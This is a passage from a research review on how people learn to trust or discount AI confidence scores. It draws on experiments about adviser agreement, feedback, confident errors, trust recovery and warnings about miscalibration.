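People who know least about a subject therefore learn least from agreement, and they often need the AI most. The calculation also assumes that users know their own accuracy exactly. In the city experiment, where agreement was the only evidence, people recognized miscalibration no better than chance.

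The table suggests that giving more weight to agreement on questions where one feels sure is a sensible shortcut for judging an adviser. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) proposes that people do this when they have no feedback. Someone who is 95% sure of an answer has good reason to trust an adviser less for contradicting it, while someone who was guessing has little reason to.

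Their first experiment tested this with 46 people, who judged over 500 trials which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. After answering, participants heard one of four simulated human advisers choose the left or right box, saying either "I'm sure" or "I think". Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Every adviser sounded sure half the time, so the advisers in each pair differed only in discrimination.

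People were more influenced by the accurate advisers, and by those whose "I'm sure" was reliable. This held for both the half who heard a tone when their final answer was wrong and the half who got no feedback on individual trials. The task kept people's own accuracy near 70%, so they would have agreed with the better advisers on about 62% of trials and with the worse ones on about 54%, a difference they could use over hundreds of trials.

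Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable effect of feedback, but with 23 people in each group they could have missed a moderate one. We can also infer little from the results about how quickly people learn, because their responses did not change significantly during the experiment.

Agreement is misleading when the adviser makes the same mistakes as the user. In a second experiment, again with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied agreement and accuracy separately. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time. It agreed with about 79% of their right answers and 83% of their wrong ones, so its agreement should have made them slightly less confident. People without feedback nevertheless put more trust in advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy had no apparent effect on their ratings. Feedback led people to rate accurate advisers as more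 trustworthy, though agreement still raised the ratings.

People judge machines in a similar way. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, had online workers make 30 predictions about speed dates with help from an AI that showed its prediction but not its confidence. The first 20 were cases that people in a pilot study had felt confident about, whether or not they were right. The AI agreed with the majority in the pilot on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. Workers got no feedback, and those in groups with more agreement followed the AI more on the last ten predictions.

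In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told workers after the first 20 cases that the AI had got either 50% or 80% of them right. After that, workers' reliance on the AI depended mostly on this figure, and their agreement with the AI no longer had a clear effect. Giving people an accuracy figure protects them from trusting an AI just because it shares their mistakes. But Lu and Yin note that people may then ignore useful information in when they agree or disagree with the AI.

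### Fifty answers with immediate feedback

The most direct evidence on learning to correct an AI's confidence comes from the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers (March 2026). Its 200 participants used the AI's displayed confidence to judge whether each of 50 answers was right. They received immediate feedback and earned one cent for each correct judgement. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was or how its confidence related to its accuracy. The task took about nine minutes.

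| Confidence display | Judgements correct, trials 1–10 | Judgements correct, trials 41–50 | People who did not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | Under 15% |
| Inflated | 55% | 87% | Under 15% |
| Deflated | 62% | 88% | Under 15% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 44% |

By the last ten trials, inflated confidence no longer did measurable harm. People who saw it accepted 19% of wrong answers, down from 62% in the first ten trials. They also accepted 92% of right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything the AI suggested.

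Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted someone as a learner if they judged more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly, and 44% of people who saw the reversed display did not reach that level. The group average of 69% therefore includes both people who worked out the pattern and people who did little better than guessing.

### How the learning works

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model of how people translate displayed confidence into a belief about the AI's accuracy. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A confidence of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, and 10% has −2.2. If the AI displays confidence $c_t$ on trial $t$, the accuracy the person perceives, $v_t$, is given by

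$$\ln\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t \ln\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The term $b_t$ is baseline trust. A higher value means the person thinks the AI is more accurate at every level of confidence. The term $w_t$ is sensitivity to displayed confidence. If $w_t = 1$ and $b_t = 0$, the person takes displayed confidence literally. If $w_t = 0$, they ignore it, and if $w_t$ is negative, they treat high confidence as a sign of error.

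After each trial, the person compares what happened with what they expected. If $g_t$ is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, the prediction error is $\delta_t = g_t - v_t$. Both terms then change in proportion to it:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,\delta_t \qquad\qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,\delta_t\,\ln\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set how far each term moves, and the model allows different rates for right and wrong answers.

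Li and Steyvers estimate that people began with an average baseline trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69. For someone who starts there and sees 90% confidence:

- The log-odds of their perceived accuracy are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, so they think the AI is about 89% likely to be right.
- The AI turns out to be wrong, which gives a prediction error of −0.89.
- In the inflated group, the learning rates after an error were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19, and sensitivity to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59.
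- The next time the AI displays 90%, the log-odds are 0.19 + 0.59 × 2.20 = 1.49, so perceived accuracy is about 82%.

One error lowered perceived accuracy at 90% confidence by about seven percentage points. It also lowered perceived accuracy at 50% confidence from about 65% to 55%, even though the AI didn't display 50% confidence on that trial. Learning can be fast partly because people in the model don't have to learn about each confidence level separately.

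But participants in the inflated group almost certainly never saw a wrong answer displayed with 90% confidence. Under the distributions that Li and Steyvers used, only about one wrong answer in 4,000 would have been displayed at that level. Most errors came at around 50%. From the same starting point, an error at 50% lowers perceived accuracy at that level from 65% to about 58%. By trial 50, baseline trust in this group had fallen to −1.9, so people thought that an answer displayed with 50% confidence had only about a 13% chance of being right.

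The fitted learning rates differ between right and wrong answers. In the inflated group, baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers (0.46 against 0.29), while sensitivity changed much faster after right answers (0.55 against 0.05). The deflated group showed the opposite pattern. Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritize the feedback that best reveals how the AI is miscalibrated, such as a confident mistake by an overconfident AI.

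The sensitivity figures only weakly support that conclusion. The model multiplies each change in sensitivity by the log-odds of the displayed confidence, which are zero at 50%. Displayed confidence clustered around 50% for wrong answers in the inflated group and for right answers in the deflated group, so these answers could barely change anyone's sensitivity, whatever the learning rate. The estimated learning rate is close to zero in exactly these two cases, so the asymmetry may partly reflect the confidence scores the experiment used.

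With the reversed display, the model's estimate of learners' average sensitivity ended at −2.15, so they had started to treat high confidence as a warning. Non-learners ended at 0.01. They had stopped following the display but had not discovered how to use it. Ignoring it would at least have protected them from being misled. Li and Steyvers trace the difference to learning rates for sensitivity, which after an error were 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. But they had sorted people by how well they learned, so a large difference in learning rates was almost inevitable and doesn't explain why some people adapted and others didn't.

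### Why this was an easy case

In the dot experiment, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Under the published distributions, answers that the inflated display showed with 70% confidence were right only about 26% of the time, while those shown with 80% were right about 95% of the time. Participants therefore only had to find a cut-off at about 75% and accept everything above it, without learning how accurate the AI was at each level. An ideal observer who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of answers correctly.

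Real systems' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less cleanly than the dot AI's. The dot AI's AUC works out at more than 0.99, compared with 0.80 for GPT-6 Sol on medical questions. A user of a system like GPT-6 Sol can't find a confidence cut-off with nearly all the right answers above it and nearly all the wrong ones below. If answers displayed at 80% confidence are right 70% of the time, any single success or failure gives the user little evidence that the displayed confidence is too high.

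The feedback was also unusually good because it came immediately after every answer and made it clear who was right. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder with delayed or missing feedback, and that 50 trials in one session don't measure how long the learning lasts.

Finally, participants had no usable judgement of their own, so they could focus fully on the link between the AI's confidence and its correctness. Someone who is also solving the problem has to work out whether the AI's confidence, their own confidence or both misled them. But their knowledge might also help them spot a bad answer, so having their own judgement could speed up learning in some tasks and slow it in others.

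Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can learn to correct an AI's confidence, developers could tolerate more miscalibration and concentrate on supporting its users. Their experiment supports this when the AI's confidence distinguishes well between its right and wrong answers and users find out whether most of those answers were right. It gives much less reason to expect users of an ordinary chatbot to correct its confidence.

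### People can learn who is accurate without correcting their confidence

An earlier experiment on human advisers was less encouraging, even though participants saw the correct answer after every trial. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, Stanciu and Fiser (2022) asked 60 people to watch two fictitious players guess which of two pictures showed a particular kind of alien. The players marked their confidence on a slider. Participants watched 120 trials, and after every 30 they also saw how many answers each player had got right and each player's average confidence.

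Participants then placed 60 bets of their own, without seeing the pictures or getting feedback. The two players always disagreed, so participants had to choose which one to believe for each bet. The players were equally accurate, but one was calibrated while the other was about 15 points overconfident or underconfident, depending on the group. To bet well, a participant had to subtract 15 points from the overconfident player's ratings, or add 15 to the underconfident player's, before comparing the two players.

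People comparing an overconfident player with a calibrated one should have believed the overconfident player only when that player was more confident by over 15 points. On average, they chose whichever player was more confident, with almost no adjustment. The other group, who compared an underconfident player with a calibrated one, slightly favoured the calibrated player when they should have given the underconfident one a 15-point advantage.

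Inattention doesn't explain this. In another pairing, the same participants watched two players who were equally confident but differed in accuracy. They gave the more accurate player an advantage of about 13 points, close to the ideal 15. So they could learn how often a player was right and use this sensibly, but they did not compare it with how confident the player had claimed to be.

Participants also saw enough evidence to detect a 15-point error. The players were right 70% or 80% of the time, and at those accuracies an ideal observer would need at most about 64 checked answers to detect an error of that size. Participants saw almost twice that many.

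The results may differ from those of the dot experiment because people learned in different ways. Li and Steyvers had participants commit to a judgement about each answer and then told them whether they had judged correctly, so they could tell from each mistake that they needed to change how they judged. Stanciu and Fiser had people watch two players at once and apply what they had learned only later. The dot AI's much better discrimination would also have helped. No experiment has varied these features separately, and Stanciu and Fiser urge caution about their results because people differed widely in how they treated the overconfident player. Still, seeing a record of past answers may not be enough to make people discount inflated confidence.

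### When feedback is missing, late or unused

Ten of the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues examined gave outcome feedback to at least some participants, and only three of those ten looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time. Relative to the better of the person or the AI working alone, people working with an AI did an estimated 0.34 standard deviations better in studies with feedback than in studies without it (95% credible interval −0.01 to 0.69). But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies that provided it could explain the difference.

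A newer experiment did assign feedback at random. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 420 undergraduates answer reasoning questions and then receive advice from an AI on five of them. Some held a short conversation with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, while others saw only a one-line hint. The AI's first four pieces of advice were either all right or all wrong. On the fifth question, it always argued against a right answer of which the participant had been very sure. The figures are the share of people who then switched to the wrong answer:

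| Advice and feedback | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

People responded to the AI's record only if they got feedback. Without it, an AI that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. Participants also could not judge the AI by how often it agreed with them, because Jones and colleagues had it agree with each participant on two of the first four questions, whatever its accuracy. That probably explains why the participants without feedback learned nothing useful, while participants in Pescetelli and Yeung's study could tell good advisers from bad ones.

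Feedback also made people more willing to accept a confident falsehood after four good answers (67% against 38%). People can learn from four answers that an AI is usually wrong, but not that it is nearly always right, because an AI that is right 80% of the time will still get four in a row right about 41% of the time.

Even with feedback, people learned more slowly than they could have. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues with 123 students, an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people on a question they were unsure about. After four straight errors, an ideal observer deciding whether an AI is right 90% or 50% of the time would favour 50% by odds of 625 to 1. The experiment did not vary displayed confidence, so it shows how people learn about an AI's accuracy, not how they learn to correct the confidence percentages it displays.

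Without feedback, people don't seem to learn from repetition. In a repeat of that earlier experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues found no systematic change in reliance from one conversation to the next. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people combine an AI's recommendation with what they already believe, also gave no explicit feedback and found no overall learning.

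When feedback comes late, people may not know which decision caused the result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people playing a naval strategy game with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Half the players saw each adviser's confidence. Players received recommendations every minute but saw their final score only at the end of the game, which lasted up to seven minutes. After a bad score, they often delayed their next attack, although the timing of their defence had affected the score much more.

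Parakh and Feigh's results can't show whether displaying confidence helped, because the sample is small and they combined the players who saw confidence with those who didn't. But late results would make it hard for anyone to learn about displayed confidence, since they couldn't tell from one bad outcome after seven recommendations, each with a different confidence level, which level was too high.

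People also sometimes show no response to prompt feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating stayed the same 67.3% of the time.

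Biswas and colleagues compared these ratings with a Bayesian benchmark that treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a set number of earlier answers. If someone starts at 80% and that belief counts as ten answers, eight of them correct, one error should lower it to 8/11, or about 73%. On average, people changed their ratings by about half as much as the benchmark, which in this example would leave them at about 76%. When they did change a rating, they changed it by about as much as the benchmark.

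An unchanged rating doesn't prove that someone learned nothing. Biswas and colleagues note that people may round their ratings or leave out small changes. The benchmark change is also often very small. After nine answers on a task, for example, a person from the example above who is still at 80% should rise only to 81% if the tenth answer is right. Someone who uses the scale in steps of five would report no change, even if their belief had moved by the right amount.

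## What do a few confident errors do to later reliance?

A few confident errors can make people cautious long after the errors stop. In the main experiment on this question, people were soon judging an AI's answers almost as well as before, but they kept betting less money on their judgements. Results from later studies differ on how long this caution lasts, and few studies have followed people for more than one session.

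### Five confident errors in a betting game

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had online participants judge a simulated question-answering system. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that decision. They then learned whether they had won the bet. ChatGPT made up the questions, which lacked some key fact so that nobody could know or look up the answers. A session took about seven minutes.

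The control group of 39 people saw only normal questions. Another 30 people saw ten normal questions, then five confident errors, then 45 more normal questions.

| Type of question | How often the AI was right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 45–85% | 20–55% |
| Confident error | Never | – | 70–100% |
| Right with low confidence | Always | 10–40% | – |

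Strictly speaking, the normal questions were not calibrated, although the paper says they were. Answers displayed above 55% were always right and those below 45% always wrong, which gives an ECE of about 0.27. The displayed confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUC of about 0.96. Someone who accepted every answer displayed at 45% or more would have judged 91% of the answers correctly. That rule failed on the confident errors, yet ECE was about the same in sessions with nine such errors as in sessions with none.

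People who saw the five errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%. A separate breakdown of the questions after the errors shows a smaller gap in judgement, with 86% correct against the control group's 92% up to question 40, and 90% against 92% after it. The 78% and 89% figures probably cover the whole session, including the five errors. Misjudging all five would by itself lower a person's score by eight points.

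To measure the change in each person's bets, Dhuliawala and colleagues used an interrupted time series, a method that looks for a sudden step in a sequence of measurements:

$$\text{bet}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2\,[t > 15] + \dots$$

Here $t$ is the question number, $\beta_0$ is the starting level, and $\beta_1$ is a steady trend, included because people tend to bet more as they learn the game. The bracket equals 1 after question 15 and 0 before it, so $\beta_2$ is the shift in bets after that question, beyond the trend. The omitted terms account for the similarity between neighbouring bets. The estimate of $\beta_2$ was −1.4 cents, so a person whose trend predicted a bet of 6.8 cents would have bet about 5.4 cents.

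The method compares people with themselves, so the result can't come from a group that happened to contain many timid bettors. But it uses only 15 bets from before the step, and people made five of those during the errors, when they may already have been betting less. The comparison with the control group gives a similar result, with bets 1.2 cents lower up to question 40 and 1.5 cents lower after it.

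Participants who thought an answer was wrong bet that it was wrong, so the bet measures their trust in their own reading of the AI's displayed confidence rather than their willingness to accept its answers. The paper treats the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but these participants hadn't necessarily begun to reject its advice.

### From one error to nine

Other groups, of 27 to 39 people each, saw one, three, seven or nine confident errors from question 11 onward.

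| Confident errors | Estimated step in bets | Average bet after question 40 | Judged correctly after question 40 | Earned per question after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

The drop in bets grows with the number of errors up to five, then levels off or shrinks. Late judgement shows no steady pattern, and the groups are so small that differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. In every row, people who had seen confident errors were still betting less than the control group at the end of the session, at least 20 questions after the last error.

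The five-error group earned less afterward mostly because of these smaller bets. Someone who bets 6.7 cents and is right 92% of the time gains about 5.6 cents a question. Cutting the bet to 5.35 cents lowers the gain to 4.5 cents, and cutting accuracy to 88% as well lowers it to 4.1. By this rough calculation, the smaller bets account for about 70% of the lost earnings and worse judgement for the rest.

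A group of 40 people saw five correct answers given with low confidence instead of the confident errors. Their bets fell below the control group's, but not as far as those of people who had seen the confident errors. Their earnings fell almost as far, however, to 4.2 cents a question afterward, compared with 4.0 for the confident-error group and 5.2 for the control group.

### Is it a mistake to stay cautious?

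That depends on what someone should believe about a system that has already changed once. In the first ten questions, a participant would typically have seen two or three answers displayed at 70% or more, all correct. They then saw five in a row that were wrong. Participants had no indication that the fault was over or that it wouldn't return.

Suppose a user thinks of the AI as having normal spells and faulty ones, with some chance $h$ that a fault begins on any given question. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from few observations, puts $h$ at $2/(n+2)$ after $n$ normal questions and one fault. Faulty questions always came with confidence of 70% or more, whereas only about 26% of normal ones did. If the last question was normal, the chance that the next answer displayed at 70% or more is a new confident error is therefore

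$$\frac{h}{h + 0.26\,(1-h)}$$

Five questions after the errors stop, the user has seen 15 normal questions, so $h$ is about 12% and the chance of a new confident error is about 34%. By the end of the session, the user has seen 55 normal questions, so $h$ is 3.5% and the chance is about 12%. It was sensible to be wary at first, but that wariness should have shrunk by nearly two thirds. Instead, the average bet barely changed, from 5.4 cents up to question 40 to 5.3 cents after it.

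People also seem to have become cautious about too many answers. Every confident error was displayed at 70% confidence or more, so they had reason to doubt only the later answers in that range, about a quarter of the total. Bets on those answers would have had to fall by more than 5 cents to account for the whole average drop of 1.4 cents. People probably also bet less on lower-confidence answers, even though those had not misled them.

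A bet could win as much as it could lose, so anyone more than 50% sure of their judgement would earn the most on average by betting the full 10 cents. Even the control group bet much less than that. Participants' caution is defensible if they dislike losing money, because a display that has misled them five times gives them a reason to bet less, even when doing so lowers their expected earnings.

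Caution is easier to justify outside the game. Trusting a confident error about a drug dose can do far more harm than distrusting a right answer. Users also check only some of the answers, so they get less evidence that a fault has ended. In the experiment, though, the failure of bets to recover looks mostly like a mistake.

### Why constant miscalibration is easier to live with

This lasting caution seems to conflict with the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, where people learned to correct for inflated confidence within 50 trials. In both experiments, participants had no knowledge of their own to draw on and got immediate feedback.

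The findings conflict less when compared on the same measure. After question 40, people who had seen five confident errors judged 90% of answers correctly, so they too had largely learned to read the display. The lasting damage was in how much they staked. Li and Steyvers paid a flat cent for each correct judgement and did not measure stakes, so their participants might have remained just as wary without the results showing it.

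The two groups also faced different problems. When an AI always overstates its confidence in the same way, each outcome adds evidence about a single fixed rule. When an AI is reliable, then wrong five times, then reliable again, its user has to decide which part of the record still applies. Any correction the user learned during the errors was wrong five questions later, and a user who averages the whole record will stay cautious for a long time. By question 60, a typical participant who saw the errors had seen 14 or 15 correct answers and five wrong ones displayed at 70% confidence or more, a success rate of about 74%. A control participant had seen about 16 answers at that confidence, all of them correct.

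If people simply learned from each trial and gave recent results more weight, as Li and Steyvers describe, their reliance should recover substantially over 45 normal questions. Judgements fit that prediction fairly well, but bets don't. People may update their reading of a display from recent results while keeping a separate, longer memory of having been let down by it. An experiment could test this by adding bets to a game with constant overconfidence.

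### Distrust spreads to other subjects

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether confident errors about one subject affect trust in another. They mixed mathematics with trivia, told the 62 participants which was which, and put the confident errors in mathematics for half of them and in trivia for the other half. Bets fell by an estimated 0.94 cents on the affected type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. People distinguished between the subjects, but more than half of the drop carried over. The published estimates pool the two groups, so they don't show whether errors in mathematics hurt trust in trivia more than the reverse.

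People also carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) report the original analysis of their three-task experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. The simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. People who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task rated it three or four points higher at the start of the next.

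Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would judge the system afresh on each task. That seems too strict, because how a system performs on one task is usually some evidence of how it will perform on another. The strength of that evidence depends on the system. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's good calibration on portraits was a poor guide to its answers about financial documents.

When people can't check an AI's answers in one area, they may judge it by its answers in an area they can check. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, asked 300 people whether an AI had correctly identified shapes or animals. The AI phrased its answers with full certainty, as in "I am certain this animal is a Kakapo". Half the items were familiar, such as cats and circles, and half were obscure or made up. Participants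 got no feedback but could spot errors on the familiar items. The odds that they agreed with the AI about an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just got a familiar item right as if it had just got one wrong. Judging the AI this way works only if its errors on familiar items predict its errors on unfamiliar ones.

Distrust can spread to systems that had no part in the error. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes 13 experiments in which over 3,000 people read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure lowered opinions of other AIs more than a human official's failure lowered opinions of other officials.

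### Does trust come back?

Nobody seems to have repeated the betting game directly. Later experiments on recovery mostly measure how much people say they trust an AI. This is weaker evidence about reliance, because people in the city experiment gave similar trust ratings to AIs they followed at very different rates.

A single error often does little lasting harm. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people assess 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors but recovered quickly. Reliance fell only after early errors, and it also recovered. This fits the betting game, where one confident error had no significant effect. But in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) found that trust recovered slowly after one error on the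 third of 20 trivia answers. Their 68 participants rated the answers as reliable again well before they trusted the model, which resembles the difference between judgements and bets. Showing confidence scores restored trust no faster than explaining what the system could do or giving users feedback and control.

Differing circumstances probably explain some of the disagreement. In a pilot study with clinicians, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, trust declined over one series of 21 cases and stayed fairly stable over another, depending on which cases the clinicians saw and where the errors fell.

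An AI's message to people after its errors can do more to restore their trust than its later accuracy. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, the AI was right 80% of the time for ten items, 20% for the next ten and 80% for the last ten. On a seven-point scale, trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals, and better accuracy alone restored only part of the loss. Before the last ten items, some participants read a message saying that the developers had updated the model. Their trust ended about 0.7 points higher than that of people who read no message, and above where it had started. An apology helped less, and a denial of responsibility was the least effective message.

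An announced update gives people a reason to attribute the errors to an older system. Participants in the betting game had no such reason. But the AI was no more accurate at the end than at the beginning, so its performance did not justify the extra trust. Any developer can display such a message, whether or not they have fixed the fault.

Admitting a mistake also helps chatbots keep people's trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot kept more credibility when it corrected its own error than when a web page or another chatbot did, although some people's trust stayed below its earlier level. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, a language model guided people through building LEGO cars, and they trusted it more when it admitted its mistakes than when it didn't.

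Many users of real assistants report that errors have not reduced their trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT's false but plausible answers. Among those who used such systems, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Most already knew that chatbots make things up, so they learned less from an error than someone ten questions into a betting game would. One respondent trusted the system completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when the answer mattered. Some of the reported loss came from the survey, which showed people an example of a false answer.

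Evidence from longer use suggests that reliance can recover after errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that the gaps between uses in ordinary life might weaken both trust and mistrust, which a seven-minute session can't test. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a December 2025 doctoral dissertation, includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, in which the AI's performance changed. It also includes interviews with logistics staff who had used an AI planning tool for several years. It concludes that familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, though not always appropriately, and that some early experiences continued to distort how much people relied on the AI.

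## Does warning people about miscalibration help?

People learn slowly from experience that an AI's confidence is wrong, which is a reason to warn them. In the main experiment on whether this helps, people who knew that an AI was overconfident accepted less of its bad advice but also rejected more of its good advice, and their decisions were hardly any better. Correcting the scores before anyone sees them looks more promising, although there is less evidence for that than one might expect.

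### A warning and ten rounds of practice

The team that ran the city experiment repeated it with 126 new participants, again 42 for each AI, but told them at the start whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on the explanation and tick a box to confirm they understood it. They then practised on ten photographs, learning after each one whether their final answer was right and, after all ten, how accurate they and the AI had been. They received no feedback on the 30 photographs in the main test.

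About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem, compared with just over a quarter before. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41% to 32% (p = 0.006), but disuse rose from 73% to 80% (p = 0.003). The accuracy people gained from the AI's help went from 7.2 to 8.0 percentage points, not a significant improvement (p = 0.62).

The counts behind these rates, worked out in the same way as for the first experiment, are easier to interpret.

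| Decisions per group (out of 1,260) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident AI, no warning | 236 | 145 | 91 |
| Overconfident AI, warning and practice feedback | 173 | 72 | 101 |
| Underconfident AI, no warning | 147 | 65 | 82 |
| Underconfident AI, warning and practice feedback | 174 | 86 | 88 |
| Calibrated AI, no information | 238 | 88 | 150 |
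| Calibrated AI, information and practice feedback | 241 | 83 | 158 |

People who knew about the AI's overconfidence gave up half as many right answers as people who didn't, a bigger benefit than the misuse rates suggest. But they also corrected 63 fewer mistakes, which nearly cancelled out that benefit. Warning people could still be worthwhile where giving up a right answer does more harm than leaving a mistake uncorrected.

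People who correctly discounted the inflated scores would have behaved like those with the calibrated AI. The warned participants discounted the scores much more than that. In the first experiment, people switched to the AI's answer 40.5% of the time when its average confidence was 60%, and 57.0% of the time when it was 70%. In the second experiment, they switched 46.1% of the time with the overconfident AI and 44.9% with the underconfident one. By linear interpolation between the first experiment's two rates, both groups acted as if the AI's average confidence were about 63%.

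By this rough estimate, people took about 17 points off the overconfident AI's scores when they should have taken off 10, and added only about 3 to the underconfident AI's scores when they should have added 10. Both groups ended up similarly wary of the display, even though people using the underconfident AI had reason to trust it more.

### Why distrust spread to the answers

The researchers' explanation is that people who stopped trusting the confidence scores also stopped trusting the predictions, although the AI was right 70% of the time throughout. On a seven-point scale, trust in the predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 for the overconfident AI and from 5.0 to 4.4 for the underconfident one, but stayed close to 5 for the calibrated one. The researchers suggest that people judge computers by the standards they apply to each other, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence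 like a lack of skill.

Some loss of trust in the overconfident AI was reasonable, since a person who had assumed it was right 80% of the time and then learned the figure was 70% should trust it less. But this can't explain why trust in the underconfident AI also fell, or why trust in both ended up below trust in the calibrated AI, whose users received the same kind of accuracy feedback. The comparison with the calibrated AI is the best evidence that distrust of the scores spread to the predictions. Trust in the scores and trust in the predictions were also correlated (0.65), but that could be partly because some people give high ratings to everything in a survey.

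The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, an error twice as large as the real one. Someone who applied that example to the scores would have treated 80% as 60%, which is close to what people did. But the warning about underconfidence also used a 20-point example, and people barely raised their reliance.

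The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the practice feedback, because everyone received both. Separating them would have required one group with only the warning and another with only the feedback. The before-and-after comparison is also between two experiments with separately recruited participants, so other differences between the participants could account for some of the change. The two calibrated groups behaved almost identically, which makes this less of a concern. It also suggests that practice feedback changes little when it confirms what the display already implies.

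### What people need in order to correct a score

To correct a score, a user needs to know the direction and size of its error at each level of confidence. The warning gave only the direction, and ten practice photographs were too few to estimate the size. An AI that gets seven out of ten right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The participants in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment received no warning, but they learned to correct inflated confidence over 50 rounds of feedback with an unusually informative display.

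Even knowing the average size of the error isn't enough. Suppose three AIs each show 70% confidence on half of their answers and 90% on the other half, and each is right 70% of the time overall.

| AI | Right when it shows 70% | Right when it shows 90% | Best way to read the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly inflated | 60% | 80% | Subtract ten points |
| Uninformative | 70% | 70% | Ignore the score |
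| Inflated only at the low end | 50% | 90% | Believe 90%, but read 70% as 50% |

A warning that the AI is "overconfident by ten points on average" would be true of all three AIs. But a user who is 75% sure of a different answer should switch when the AI with evenly inflated confidence shows 90%, and should never switch for the AI whose confidence is uninformative.

The standing disclaimers on chatbots give users even less information. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) put the same disclaimer on every piece of a language model's advice, and acknowledges that its effect may fade in long-term use. A notice that never changes might make people more careful in general, but it can't help them decide which answers to doubt.

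A precise warning requires a record of how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. A developer who has that record can usually correct the scores instead, so users don't have to adjust them themselves. Precise warnings make more sense when the people who know about the error can't change the display, for example at a hospital that bought its software from another company.

### Correcting the scores or hiding them

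The city experiments give the most direct estimate of how much correcting the AI's displayed confidence could help. Replacing the overconfident AI with the calibrated one raised the net gain from 91 right answers to 150, or by about 4.7 percentage points of accuracy. The warning and practice feedback added 0.8 points. The 4.7-point gain assumes a perfect correction, and a real one depends on having enough checked answers from the same kind of task.

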